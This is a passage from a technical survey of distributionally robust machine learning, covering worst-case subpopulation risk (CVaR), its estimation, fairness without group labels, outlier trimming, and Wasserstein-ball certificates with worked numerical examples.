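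The experiments by Hu and colleagues fit the theory reasonably well, although they use only linear models. They cover eight datasets, four of them grouped in two different ways, for twelve comparisons at a KL radius of 0.5. Training against the unstructured ball gave a higher ordinary error than standard training in all twelve. Training against the grouped ball lowered the worst-case error over groups in eleven. On a letter-recognition task with classes as the groups, this error fell from 36.6% under standard training to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%.

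Hu and colleagues acknowledge that part of this improvement comes from measuring the grouped method by the quantity it optimises. The guarantee also covers only changes in the mix of the chosen groups. If night scenes become harder because of a new camera or heavier rain, the distribution within a group has changed and the grouped bound no longer applies.

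## Worst-case subpopulations of a given size

The grouped ball of Hu and colleagues requires a list of groups, but developers often don't know which groups their system serves badly. They can instead specify only a minimum share $\alpha$, and require the average loss to stay below a limit in every subpopulation that makes up at least that share of the centre's population.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define a subpopulation as a component of a mixture. A distribution $Q$ qualifies if $P = aQ + (1-a)Q'$ for some share $a \ge \alpha$ and some other distribution $Q'$. This is equivalent to a cap on the likelihood ratio:

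$$L(z) \le \frac{1}{\alpha} \quad \text{for all } z.$$

If $Q$ is a component with share $a \ge \alpha$, then $aQ$ cannot exceed $P$ anywhere, so $L \le 1/a \le 1/\alpha$. Conversely, if $L \le 1/\alpha$, subtracting $\alpha Q$ from $P$ leaves no negative weights, and rescaling the remainder gives $Q'$. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, point out that this set is also a ball of radius $\log(1/\alpha)$, with the logarithm of the largest value of $L$ as the divergence.

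The worst distribution in the set is easy to find. An adversary has a total weight of 1 to hand out and can give each input at most $1/\alpha$ times its weight under $P$. The best strategy is to give the highest losses the maximum weight until the total runs out, which happens after a fraction $\alpha$ of the population. The worst-case risk is therefore the mean of the worst $\alpha$ fraction of losses, which finance researchers call the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The general dual reduces here to a minimum over one threshold:

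$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha} E_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big] \right\}, \qquad (x)_+ = \max(x, 0).$$

The best $\eta$ is the loss at the edge of the worst $\alpha$ fraction.

This specification protects every group with a share $a \ge \alpha$, even if nobody has named it. The distribution of the group's members has a likelihood ratio of $1/a$ inside the group and 0 outside, so it satisfies the cap, and the group's average loss is at most $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$. The argument also applies to overlapping groups and combinations of attributes, such as older patients of one race.

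Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had earlier obtained the same protection with a chi-square ball of radius $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is 81 when $\alpha = 0.1$. A radius of $1/\alpha - 1$, here 9, would be enough, because the likelihood ratio averages 1 and never exceeds $1/\alpha$, so its square averages at most $1/\alpha$. Both balls also contain distributions whose likelihood ratio exceeds $1/\alpha$. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, prove that CVaR is never above the worst-case risk over Hashimoto and colleagues' ball, so CVaR is the tighter bound on the worst group's risk.

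### Which variables may define a group

Suppose a classifier has a 2% error rate on 90% of people and a 30% error rate on the other 10%. Its overall error rate is 4.8%. The worst-case error rate depends on what information the adversary may use to pick a subpopulation.

| The adversary may select people by | Worst tenth | Worst fifth | Smallest share with at most 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 4.8% | 4.8% | any share |
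| An observed feature that separates the two groups | 30% | 16% | about 16% |
| The realised errors | 48% | 24% | 24% |

In the middle row, the adversary can use only a set of observed variables $Z$. The threshold formula then applies to the average loss among people with the same $Z$, $\mu(Z) = E_P[\ell \mid Z]$, rather than each person's own loss. For the worst fifth, the best threshold is $\eta = 0.02$. Only the high-error tenth has an average loss above this threshold, by 0.28, so the worst-case average loss is $0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.28 / 0.2 = 0.16$.

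In the last row, the adversary can pick out the 4.8% of people for whom the classifier was wrong and fill the rest of the tenth with people for whom it was right. The error rate in that tenth is then 4.8/10, or 48%. For a 0-1 loss, the bound is $p/\alpha$, capped at 1. It therefore depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate, a weakness that Hu and colleagues found in other divergence balls. No one could have identified this tenth before seeing the errors. The 30% figure is for a group that a hospital or a city could actually have in greater numbers, but it assumes that the error rate within each feature value stays the same.

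The choice of variables in $Z$ matters more here than the choice of formula. With the feature as $Z$, CVaR and a chi-square ball of radius 9 both give 30% for the example. With realised errors as $Z$, CVaR gives 48% and the same ball gives 69%. Li and colleagues use a known theorem on risk measures to show that, under mild conditions, any worst case over reweightings that depends only on the distribution of losses is the worst of a set of weighted averages of CVaR values at different shares. Changing the divergence therefore changes the weights on the shares, whereas the choice of $Z$ determines which people can form a group. Adding variables to $Z$ can never lower the worst-case risk, because the adversary can ignore them.

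For the last column of the table, the developer chooses a tolerance instead of a share and finds $\alpha^*$, the smallest share at which the worst-case risk is within that tolerance. For a tolerance of 20%, solving $0.02 + 0.028/\alpha = 0.20$ gives $\alpha^* \approx 16\%$. Li and colleagues call this a certificate of robustness and find it by bisection, since the worst-case risk falls as the share grows. A small $\alpha^*$ is good, and a model with a large one may fail even on a majority of the population. In the example, the group with 30% error makes up 10% of people, so a certificate for shares of 16% and above doesn't cover it.

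### Estimating the worst-case risk from test data

The middle row requires $\mu(Z)$, which developers never observe. The test data contain one loss per person, and when $Z$ has many variables, no two people may share the same values. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the worst-case risk in two stages. They first use part of the test data to fit a regression $\hat\mu$ that predicts the loss from $Z$. On the other part, with $n_2$ people, they apply the threshold formula to the predicted losses and add a correction:

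$$\frac{1}{n_2} \sum_i \hat\tau(Z_i)\,\big(\ell_i - \hat\mu(Z_i)\big).$$

The weight $\hat\tau$ is $1/\alpha$ for people whose predicted loss is in the worst $\alpha$ fraction and 0 for everyone else. Cross-fitting repeats this procedure with the parts of the data in different roles and averages the results.

The correction replaces predicted losses with actual ones. If the flagged people make up exactly a share $\alpha$ of the second part, the estimate is their average actual loss. A regression that misses some of the worst subpopulation therefore makes the estimate too low on average, which is the unsafe direction for a certificate. If the regression in the example flags a tenth of people, but only half of those flagged belong to the high-error group, the estimate centres on 16%, although the true value is 30%. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own estimator,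 since a regularised regression may smooth over small regions of high loss.

The main guarantee of Li and colleagues is that, in large samples, the error of the estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and becomes normally distributed, so developers can compute confidence intervals. The regression may converge more slowly, as long as its largest error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/3}$. The distribution of $\mu(Z)$ must also be smooth around the threshold, which is not true in the example because $\mu(Z)$ takes only two values. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle such cases by adding a little random noise to the predictions. This introduces a small bias that the user controls.

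For bounded losses, Li and colleagues also prove two finite-sample bounds, both of which grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$. The first depends on the complexity of the class of regressions and is too loose for deep networks. The second uses the regression's error on held-out data instead, but it includes a term that shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Both bounds contain an unspecified constant and the distance between the best regression in the class and the true $\mu$. Developers can't compute either from the data, so their confidence in the result depends on how much they trust the regression.

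The bound from realised errors avoids this problem and holds for every choice of $Z$. If a classifier makes 480 errors on 10,000 people, a 99% upper bound on $p$ is about 5.3%, which certifies at most 53% error in every tenth of the population. But this is much higher than the 30% that a good regression could find.

Li and colleagues tested their estimator on models that predict the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. Using data from 4,788 patients, they compared linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees, and let all the input features define subpopulations. Linear regression did about as well as the others on worst-case subpopulations of every size down to 5%, which supports choosing the simplest model. But for all four models, the loss in the worst 5% was far above the average, up to six times as high.

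The second experiment tested whether the worst-case risk helps in choosing between models. The task was to assign satellite images to 62 categories of land use. Four neural networks had similar accuracy, between 59% and 61%, on images taken up to 2013. One of them, DenseNet IRM, had the lowest average loss, 2.44 against 2.78 for a model based on CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text. But the CLIP model had the lower worst-case risk over small subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, it had 56% accuracy and DenseNet IRM had 51%. On images from Africa, the region where all the models did worst, the CLIP model had 38% accuracy and DenseNet IRM had 31%.

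This is encouraging evidence for using the method to select models. However, it involves only four models and one dataset, and earlier work had already found CLIP to be unusually robust. The later images were not a subpopulation of the earlier ones, so the theorem did not guarantee this outcome.

### Letting some variables change and holding others fixed

A reviewer may have a narrower question than how a model performs on the worst tenth of patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues consider a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hospitals differ in how often doctors order a certain laboratory test, and the reviewer wants to know how a change in ordering would affect the model's accuracy if the patients stayed the same. An adversary who can choose any subpopulation might instead pick patients of a different age, which would not answer that question.

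Their method therefore fixes the distribution of some variables $F$, in this case demographics and disease status. It lets the distribution of $Z$ given $F$ change, where $Z$ records whether the doctor ordered the test. All other variables depend on $Z$ and $F$ as they did before. The adversary must select the same share $\alpha$ of people at every value of $F$, so the single threshold becomes a function of $F$:

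$$\min_{\eta(\cdot)} \; E_P\left[\eta(F) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\big(\mu(Z, F) - \eta(F)\big)_+\right].$$

The best $\eta(F)$ is a quantile of $\mu$ among people with the same $F$, so quantile regression can estimate it. Under the constraint, the worst-case risk is at most what it would be if $Z$ and $F$ could both shift.

Li and colleagues object that the proof behind this estimator contains errors and that the estimator does not appear to be debiased, because it estimates the threshold separately. They may be right about the proof, but the estimator seems sounder than they suggest. The true threshold minimises the formula, so a small error in the estimated threshold changes the result only to second order.

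Subbaswamy and colleagues checked the method against a real second hospital. They evaluated the model on 10,000 patients from hospital A, where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients. Hospital B had similar patients but an ordering rate of 23%. At a share of 39%, the worst subpopulation of hospital A also had an ordering rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy there roughly matched its actual accuracy at hospital B. The theory implies only that accuracy at B should be no lower than the worst case. The match is a good sign, but it is a single comparison, and choosing the share of 39% required knowing the ordering rate at B.

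The method also describes the worst subpopulation, which may be as useful as the accuracy figure. In smaller worst-case subpopulations, test orders were less correlated with sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would lose accuracy in hospitals that test patients widely rather than selectively.

These methods only reweight the data, so, as Subbaswamy and colleagues note, records from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, shows that a model with low loss on one group can still do badly when the inputs change. His classifiers were right on 92% of images of waterbirds against water. When he pasted the same birds onto other water backgrounds, accuracy was 93.2%, but on land backgrounds it fell to 40.6%.

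### Fairness without group labels, and the problem of outliers

If CVaR or a chi-square ball bounds the loss of every large enough group, developers could minimize that bound during training and protect minorities without collecting demographic data. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed this for online services, where users who face many errors tend to leave. The service then collects less data from their group, and the next model may serve the group even worse.

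"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" (Hashimoto et al., 2018) tests training against a chi-square ball on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, with feedback from 1,000 crowd workers. This training raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the majority. The study simulated changes in the user base over time from the survey answers, because a live experiment would have cost too much.

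The worst subpopulation can consist of mislabelled examples and corrupted records, because these have high losses just as people in a neglected group do. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that an adversary could create high-loss examples that resemble a minority group. They also considered their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the minority implied by the method may differ from the groups known to suffer discrimination.

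Suppose the task in the running example has two classes and 1% of the test labels are flipped at random. The measured error rate rises from 4.8% to 5.7%, and the realised-error bound for a tenth rises from 48% to 57%. With the observed feature as $Z$, the bound rises only from 30% to 30.4%, because random noise spreads evenly over both groups. Restricting the variables therefore protects against noise, unless the noise is concentrated among people with particular features.

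For certification, outliers mainly make the bound looser. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is contaminated, the clean population makes up at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of it, so CVaR on the full data at a share of $\alpha(1-\varepsilon)$ is a valid bound for the clean population at a share of $\alpha$. In the example, this bound is 58%, which is safe but further from the true 48%.

Training is more vulnerable to outliers, as Hu and colleagues also found. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Training against CVaR or a chi-square ball gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst demographic group. When they removed the 1,000 highest-loss examples from the 5,049 in the training set, the problem disappeared. That alone is weak evidence, since the removal may also have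 excluded people who were hard to predict but not outliers. But when they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, while both robust methods got much worse.

Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses at each training step and computes the CVaR or chi-square risk of the rest. They tested it on COMPAS, CelebA (photographs of faces) and CivilComments (online comments that may be toxic). The table shows the accuracy on the worst group.

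| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Trimming helped on all three datasets, though on COMPAS the gain over ordinary training is tiny. On CelebA, CVaR training without trimming also lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%.

These results do not establish fairness without group labels, because Zhai and colleagues used group labels on the validation set to select models and settings, and found no satisfactory way to do so without them. The best $\alpha$ on CelebA was about 0.25, but the smallest group made up only 0.8% of the data. The CVaR bound at that $\alpha$ does not cover a group that small, so the guarantee cannot explain the improvement.

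Trimming also weakens the guarantee. In the example with 1% label noise, discarding the worst 1% brings the error bound for a tenth of the population from 57% back to about 48%, the correct value. But on clean data, the same step lowers the bound from 48% to 38%, which is no longer an upper bound. We cannot tell from the losses alone whether the discarded people had wrong labels or belonged to a small group that the model always fails. Zhai and colleagues prove a bound on the worst group's risk after trimming, but it includes the term $3\alpha^{-1}\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the average squared loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, this term is about 3, so the bound is uninformative for an error rate, which cannot exceed 1.

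Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) extend this approach in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, but they do not remove the ambiguity. They also trim a share $\varepsilon$ and then take the worst share $\alpha$ of what remains. Their method includes the CVaR version of DORO as a special case. It also covers models of survival times, where one patient's loss depends on which other patients are still at risk, so sorting the losses no longer works. They report better results for the worst group on two medical benchmarks, but the user still has to supply $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$.

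Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that CVaR and related objectives are a poor starting point because they amplify extreme data points. They treat corruption of the training data separately from later shifts in deployment, which they model with a $W_1$ ball around the clean distribution. If an adversary corrupts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data, their algorithm still comes within order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the best worst-case risk. The result requires bounded covariance, a linear predictor and a convex loss with limited slope, so it does not cover deep networks. A small $W_1$ ball need not contain every subpopulation of a given size.

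## Wasserstein balls: moving inputs at a cost

With KL balls, chi-square balls and worst-case subpopulations, the adversary can only change how often each input occurs. In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can also change the inputs themselves, as long as the average transport cost stays within a fixed limit. Duality again replaces the search over distributions, this time with a minimisation over a single number. But the dual also contains a search over inputs, which is the hard part of the computation for a neural network.

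### Deriving the dual

Write $\rho$ for the budget, the largest average transport cost that the ball allows. For $W_1$ with radius $r$, the cost is the distance $d$ and $\rho = r$. For $W_2$, the cost is $d^2$ and $\rho = r^2$. The centre $P$ can be either the true population or a finite sample. The worst-case risk is

$$\sup_Q E_Q[\ell] = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \big\{ \gamma\rho + E_P[\phi_\gamma(Z)] \big\}, \qquad \phi_\gamma(z_0) = \sup_z \big\{ \ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0) \big\}.$$

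Here $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. An adversary can change the input $z_0$ to any $z$ and receives the loss $\ell(z)$ minus the penalty $\gamma c(z, z_0)$. The function $\phi_\gamma(z_0)$ is the supremum of this difference over all $z$. It is never below $\ell(z_0)$, because leaving the input unchanged incurs no penalty.

The easy direction is that the right-hand side is an upper bound for every $\gamma$. Take any $Q$ in the ball and any $\varepsilon > 0$. Some coupling of $Q$ and $P$, with $Z'$ from $Q$ and $Z$ from $P$, has an average cost of at most $\rho + \varepsilon$. By the definition of $\phi_\gamma$, every pair satisfies $\ell(Z') - \gamma c(Z', Z) \le \phi_\gamma(Z)$. Averaging over the coupling gives

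$$E_Q[\ell] = E\big[\ell(Z') - \gamma c(Z', Z)\big] + \gamma E[c(Z', Z)] \le E_P[\phi_\gamma(Z)] + \gamma(\rho + \varepsilon).$$

Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, $E_Q[\ell] \le \gamma\rho + E_P[\phi_\gamma(Z)]$ for every $Q$ in the ball and every $\gamma$, so even a badly chosen $\gamma$ gives a valid certificate. The proof assumes nothing about the loss or the cost except that the averages exist.

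### When the smallest bound is exact

Equality, or strong duality, needs more conditions. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved it for complete separable metric spaces, such as the space of vectors of pixel values. Their proof requires a lower semicontinuous cost and an upper semicontinuous loss with a finite average under $P$. For the 0-1 loss, the set of failing inputs must therefore contain its boundary. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, independently proved a similar result for costs that are a power of a distance. They also showed that the worst-case failure probability is the same whether or not the boundary counts as failure, because the adversary can push an input slightly past it.

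*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a later, shorter proof that also allows infinite transport costs, which are needed below. It treats the worst-case risk as a function of the budget. This function is concave because mixing two distributions in equal parts averages their expected losses and requires at most the average of their budgets. At every positive budget, a concave function equals the lowest of its tangent lines. The tangent with slope $\gamma$ has an intercept equal to the highest expected loss the adversary can achieve, minus $\gamma$ per unit of transport cost, when the budget is unlimited. Without a shared budget, the adversary can choose a destination for each input separately, so the intercept is $E_P[\phi_\gamma(Z)]$.

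The last step replaces a maximum over transport plans with an average of separate maxima. Zhang and colleagues prove that the dual formula holds at every positive budget exactly when this replacement is valid for every $\gamma > 0$. The replacement is valid for any finite sample, and for any measurable loss and cost on a complete separable metric space.

The dual formula requires a positive radius. Suppose $P$ puts all its weight on the point 0 of a line and every other point is a failure. At any positive radius the worst-case failure probability is 1, since the adversary can move all the weight a tiny distance. At radius zero the worst-case probability is 0, but the dual formula still gives 1.

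The worst-case risk can also be infinite. Gao and Kleywegt show that this happens at every positive radius when the loss grows faster than the transport cost as inputs move away. For example, with a squared-error loss and a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$, moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs by $r/\varepsilon$ reaches the edge of the ball and adds about $\varepsilon (r/\varepsilon)^2 = r^2/\varepsilon$ to the expected loss, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A $W_2$ ball keeps the risk finite because its transport cost grows as fast as the loss. The risk is finite with either distance for the 0-1 loss, which never exceeds 1.

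### The price of movement and the worst distribution

The best $\gamma$ is also the rate at which the worst-case risk rises with the budget, provided the risk curve has a single slope at the given budget. Blanchet and Murthy describe the worst transport plan as one that sends each input to a destination that attains the maximum in $\phi_\gamma$. If the best $\gamma$ is positive, the plan uses the whole budget. If it is zero, the budget is large enough to turn every input into one with the highest possible loss.

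*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the penalised robust risk as an ordinary average with each sample replaced by its worst penalised perturbation. It also warns that fixing $\gamma$ is a different problem from fixing the radius. For example, Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ during training, so how far the samples move depends on the network and the data.

When the ball is centred on a sample of $N$ inputs, Gao and Kleywegt prove that if a worst distribution exists, there is one with at most $N + 1$ distinct inputs. It sends all of each sample input's weight to a single destination, except that it may split one input's weight between two.

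Sometimes no distribution attains the worst case. In an example from Gao and Kleywegt, $P$ has all its mass at 0, and the loss at a point $x \ge 0$ is $\max(0, x - 1)$. With a $W_1$ radius of $r$, moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the mass to the point $r/\varepsilon$ gives an expected loss of $r - \varepsilon$. The worst-case risk is therefore $r$, but the adversary can only approach it by moving ever smaller shares ever further. The certificate remains correct, although the shifts it covers are hardly realistic.

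### Failure probabilities: nearest inputs first

For the 0-1 loss, all that matters about an input $z_0$ is $k(z_0)$, the lowest cost of turning it into a failing input. An input that already fails has $k = 0$. The adversary gains 1 by causing a failure and pays at least $\gamma k(z_0)$, so $\phi_\gamma(z_0) = (1 - \gamma k(z_0))_+$. Blanchet and Murthy thus obtain

$$q = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \big\{ \gamma\rho + E_P\big[(1 - \gamma k(Z))_+\big] \big\}.$$

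The adversary should start by moving the inputs that take the least budget to turn into failures, and continue until the budget runs out. Gao and Kleywegt call this a greedy procedure.

Suppose we know the true population $P$, and 1% of it already fails. Another 4% lies at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest failing input, and the remaining 95% lies at a distance of 2. The radius is 0.1.

- For $W_1$ the budget is 0.1. Moving the 4% costs $0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.02$. The remaining 0.08 pays for moving another $0.08/2 = 4\%$ of the population from a distance of 2. The worst-case failure probability is $1\% + 4\% + 4\% = 9\%$.
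- For $W_2$ the budget is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and the cost is the squared distance. Moving the 4% costs $0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.01$, which uses up the budget, so $q = 5\%$.
- For $W_\infty$ no input may move further than 0.1. None of the correctly handled inputs can reach a failure, so $q = 1\%$.

The dual confirms the $W_1$ figure. Its objective is

$$0.1\gamma + 0.01 + 0.04\,(1 - 0.5\gamma)_+ + 0.95\,(1 - 2\gamma)_+.$$

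Up to $\gamma = 0.5$ this equals $1 - 1.82\gamma$, which falls to 0.09. Between 0.5 and 2 it rises as $0.05 + 0.08\gamma$, and above 2 it rises faster. The minimum is therefore 9%, at $\gamma = 0.5$. At that value, the penalty for a move of length 2 equals the gain from a failure, so the adversary's objective is the same whether an input in the large group moves or stays. The plan can therefore move only 4 of the 95 percentage points. A developer who had guessed $\gamma = 1$ would have certified 13%, which is correct but looser.

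Each value of $\gamma$ gives a certificate for every radius. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the $W_1$ bound is $0.04 + 0.5r$, which is exact for radii between 0.02 and 1.92. At a radius of 0.01, the bound is 4.5%, but the true worst case is 3%.

The same population gives the following worst-case failure probabilities at other radii.

| Radius | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | 1.04% | 1% |
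| 0.1 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 8.8% | 1% |
| 1 | 54% | 30% | 5% |

The $W_\infty$ column gives the fraction of inputs that lie within the radius of a failure, which is a pointwise property averaged over the population. The $W_1$ values are much larger because the adversary can leave most inputs in place and move a few of them far. $W_2$ penalizes long moves more heavily but still allows them.

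Unlike a divergence certificate, a Wasserstein certificate can distinguish a fragile classifier from a sturdy one with the same error rate. Suppose a second classifier also fails on 1% of inputs, but the other 99% lie at a distance of 2 from failure. Its worst-case failure probability over the $W_1$ ball of radius 0.1 is 6%, compared with 9% for the first classifier. Over a total variation ball of the same radius, the worst case is 11% for both.

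Zhang and colleagues turn the calculation around, so that it gives the largest radius at which a specification holds. The claim $q \le t$ is true exactly when the closest fraction $t$ of the population would cost at least $\rho$ to move into failure:

$$t \times \big(\text{average } k \text{ among the closest fraction } t\big) \ge \rho.$$

This is a CVaR condition on closeness to failure instead of on the loss. In the example with a limit of 5%, moving the 5% of inputs closest to failure has a transport cost of 0.02 for $W_1$, so the specification holds up to a radius of 0.02. For $W_2$ the transport cost is 0.01, and the largest radius is its square root, 0.1.

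Most real populations have no gap between the failing inputs and the rest. Blanchet and Murthy show that, when the costs are spread out smoothly, $q$ is simply the share of the population within a threshold cost of failure. The threshold is set so that moving everything inside it uses up the budget. Suppose the distances to failure near the boundary are spread evenly, with a share $g$ of the population per unit of distance. For $W_1$, moving everything within a distance $u$ costs $gu^2/2$. Setting this equal to $r$ gives an increase in the failure probability of

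$$gu = \sqrt{2gr}.$$

If each 0.1 of distance contains 1% of the population, then $g = 0.1$, and a radius of 0.001 adds 1.4 percentage points to the worst-case failure probability. Cutting the radius to a quarter only halves the increase. By contrast, *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a differentiable loss whose gradient doesn't grow too quickly, a small $W_2$ radius raises the worst-case risk by about $r$ times the root mean square size of the gradient, so cutting the radius to a quarter also cuts the increase to about a quarter. A developer who certifies a smooth surrogate loss may therefore get a reassuring result at a radius where the worst-case failure probability has already risen sharply.

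### Inputs that are missing from the data

The maximum in $\phi_\gamma$ is taken over every possible input. $P$ determines only where the inputs start, so the certificate covers moves to inputs that are in neither the sample nor the population. A KL ball, by contrast, contains only reweightings of the centre's own inputs, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that adds new ones.

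Gao and Kleywegt give an example in which the KL divergence is finite but still misleading. They describe a photograph by its histogram, the share of pixels at each of 256 grey levels. A poor camera records the photograph with too little contrast, and this recorded histogram is the centre of the ball. They compare the true photograph with a third image that is too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence from the centre is 5.05 for the true photograph and 2.33 for the dark image, so any KL ball that includes the true photograph also includes the dark image. The $W_1$ distances are 30.7 and 84.0 grey levels, so the true photograph is closer under $W_1$. The KL divergence compares the share of pixels at each grey level without accounting for how similar the levels look, even for neighbours such as 100 and 101.

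However, covering unseen inputs can make it impossible to guarantee zero failures. Suppose a classifier never fails under $P$, but some failing input is reachable from every other input at a cost of at most $C$. The adversary can then move a share $\rho/C$ of the population to that input, so $q \ge \rho/C$. Every positive $W_1$ or $W_2$ radius therefore allows some failures, whereas a KL ball gives $q = 0$ when $p = 0$.

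This limit is severe for images, because no two photographs are more than 1 apart when $d$ is the largest change in any pixel. At a $W_1$ radius of $r$, the adversary can raise the share of photographs that are failures by at least $r$, so $q \ge p + r$ until $q$ reaches 1. A specification with $t = 0.05$ is false at any radius above 0.05, however good the classifier is. For $W_2$ the same argument gives $q \ge p + r^2$, so the specification fails at every radius above about 0.22.

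Even a perfect classifier is subject to this limit, because the label stays the same when the photograph changes. An adversary can turn a photograph of a stop sign into one of a speed-limit sign and keep the label "stop sign". A classifier that correctly reads the speed limit then counts as failing. Some of the worst-case risk in a $W_1$ or $W_2$ certificate may therefore come from examples with wrong labels. One remedy is to make the cost infinite for moves longer than a cap, chosen so that shorter moves don't change what the photograph shows. In the 1%/4%/95% example, a cap of 1 reduces the $W_1$ figure at a radius of 0.1 from 9% to 5%.

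### Choosing the transport cost

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) points out that KL and total variation do not depend on the distance between inputs. A Wasserstein distance does, so the choice of cost is part of the specification, and two certificates with the same radius but different costs give different guarantees.

Pixel norms are the easiest costs to compute, but the cost of a change depends on the norm. Take a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values. Under the largest-change norm, changing ten values from 0 to 1 costs 1, while brightening every value by 0.06 costs only 0.06. Under the Euclidean norm, the two changes cost nearly the same, at about 3.2 and 3.3. Neither norm closely matches what people see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change a value beside a sharp edge from 0 to 1, which costs as much under the largest-change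 norm as replacing the whole photograph. A ball of small radius under that norm therefore excludes the distribution in which every photograph shifts by one pixel.

**Feature distances** compare two photographs by the features that a network computes from them. Two views of the same junction from slightly different angles may differ in most pixels but have similar features, so a ball of moderate radius can include a change of viewpoint. However, a tiny pixel change designed to disturb the feature network can produce a large feature distance, so the ball may exclude the kind of attack that a pixel ball covers. The cost of moving between two photographs with identical features is zero, so the adversary can swap them even at a radius of zero. Blanchet and Murthy's theorem requires a positive cost between any two different inputs, but the theorem by Zhang and colleagues allows a cost of zero.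 A feature radius is also hard to explain to anyone who has to approve the specification, since it doesn't correspond to a visible amount of change.

**If changing a label has infinite cost**, only the photographs can change, so the ball excludes label shift at every radius. Even a deployment distribution with 11% stop signs instead of 10% lies outside it. The ball also excludes labelling errors, except where a photograph moves so far that it no longer matches its label.

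*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) instead gives label changes a finite weight relative to changes in the features. If changing a label costs $\kappa$, no input costs more than $\kappa$ to turn into a failure, because the adversary can make any correctly handled input fail by changing its label. In the running example, $\kappa = 1$ lowers the large group's cost from 2 to 1. The leftover budget of 0.08 can then turn another 8% of inputs into failures instead of 4%, and the worst-case failure probability rises from 9% to 13%. The paper suggests choosing the weight by domain knowledge or cross-validation. For a specification, domain knowledge seems better, because cross-validation selects the weight that works best on held-out data, which need not reflect how often labels will change in deployment.

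**Costs that allow only some coordinates to change** are infinite for any change to the others. Sinha and colleagues mention attacks on a small fixed region of an image, such as a sticker on a sign. An infinite cost outside this region keeps every other pixel fixed, so the ball excludes fog, a new camera and even the slightest overall brightening. In tabular data, a hospital could let laboratory measurements drift but hold age and sex fixed, so the joint distribution of age and sex remains that of $P$. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) uses infinite costs in this way to model shifts that leave part of the distribution unchanged.

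The cost need not be symmetric either, as Gao and Kleywegt note. For a camera whose lens gets dirty over time, a developer could assign a low cost to blurring and a high cost to sharpening. The ball would then include distributions of blurrier photographs but allow little sharpening.

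## Computing Wasserstein bounds for neural networks

To compute a Wasserstein certificate for a neural network, the developer has to find $\phi_\gamma(z_0)$ for each sample input $z_0$. This is the largest value of $\ell(z) - \gamma c(z, z_0)$ over all possible inputs $z$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and a network's loss can have many local maxima in a space of that dimension.

### Why the inner maximum is hard

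Many networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For these networks, Sinha and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find the worst change to an input inside a box, with a lower and upper limit on each coordinate. They credit the result largely to Katz and colleagues. An efficient way to decide whether the loss can reach a given level inside the box would also solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem in logic.

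The lemma covers the box problem, but the paper also applies it to the penalised maximum in $\phi_\gamma$. This is clearly right at $\gamma = 0$, because the penalty vanishes and pixel values are confined to the range from 0 to 1, which leaves a box problem. A positive $\gamma$ would need a separate argument. The lemma also shows hardness only for some choice of weights, so the problem may still be easy for a particular network.

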